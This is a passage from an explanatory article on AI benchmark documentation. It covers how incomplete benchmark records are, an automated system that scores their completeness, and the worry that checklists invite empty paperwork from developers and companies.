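The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the required information, or three of the 28 fields. Benchmark makers probably publish more than this figure suggests. Many of the fields depend on a separate database of benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry there. The median benchmark therefore almost certainly had no entry, even if its makers had written a detailed paper. Similarly, a missing temperature may mean the developer never published it or that the databases didn't record it.

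### Do checklists just reward paperwork?

Critics of checklists worry that developers will learn to fill in forms instead of building better tests. A developer could fill in the construct field with "reasoning" and the limitations field with "may not cover every case" and tell readers almost nothing. BetterBench, which weights all its criteria equally, has a similar weakness.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues also criticise checklists. They argue that manual forms are a burden, duplicate work and have seldom been widely adopted, so their system collects most information automatically. It has no pass marks or rankings, and a card can be useful with some fields empty. But it gives each benchmark a completeness score from 0 to 1, and readers could still rank benchmarks by that score, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't measure rigour.

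Some judgements are impossible without such records. Suppose two laboratories report 62% and 71% for the same model on the same benchmark. One may have set a short limit on answer length, so the model ran out of space on long problems. A reader who doesn't know the limits can't tell whether the gap comes from them, a difference in prompts or a scoring error.

This defence is convincing for specific facts that affect how people should read a score, such as the answer limit. It is much less convincing for a total that counts every completed field equally, because a buyer would learn more from five informative fields than from 28 vague ones.

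The risk of empty paperwork grows when documentation helps a company show that it complies with the law, because the company has a strong reason to make its forms look good. Regulators could reduce this risk by having an outside evaluator check a sample of the answers on the forms against the test's questions and the model's responses.
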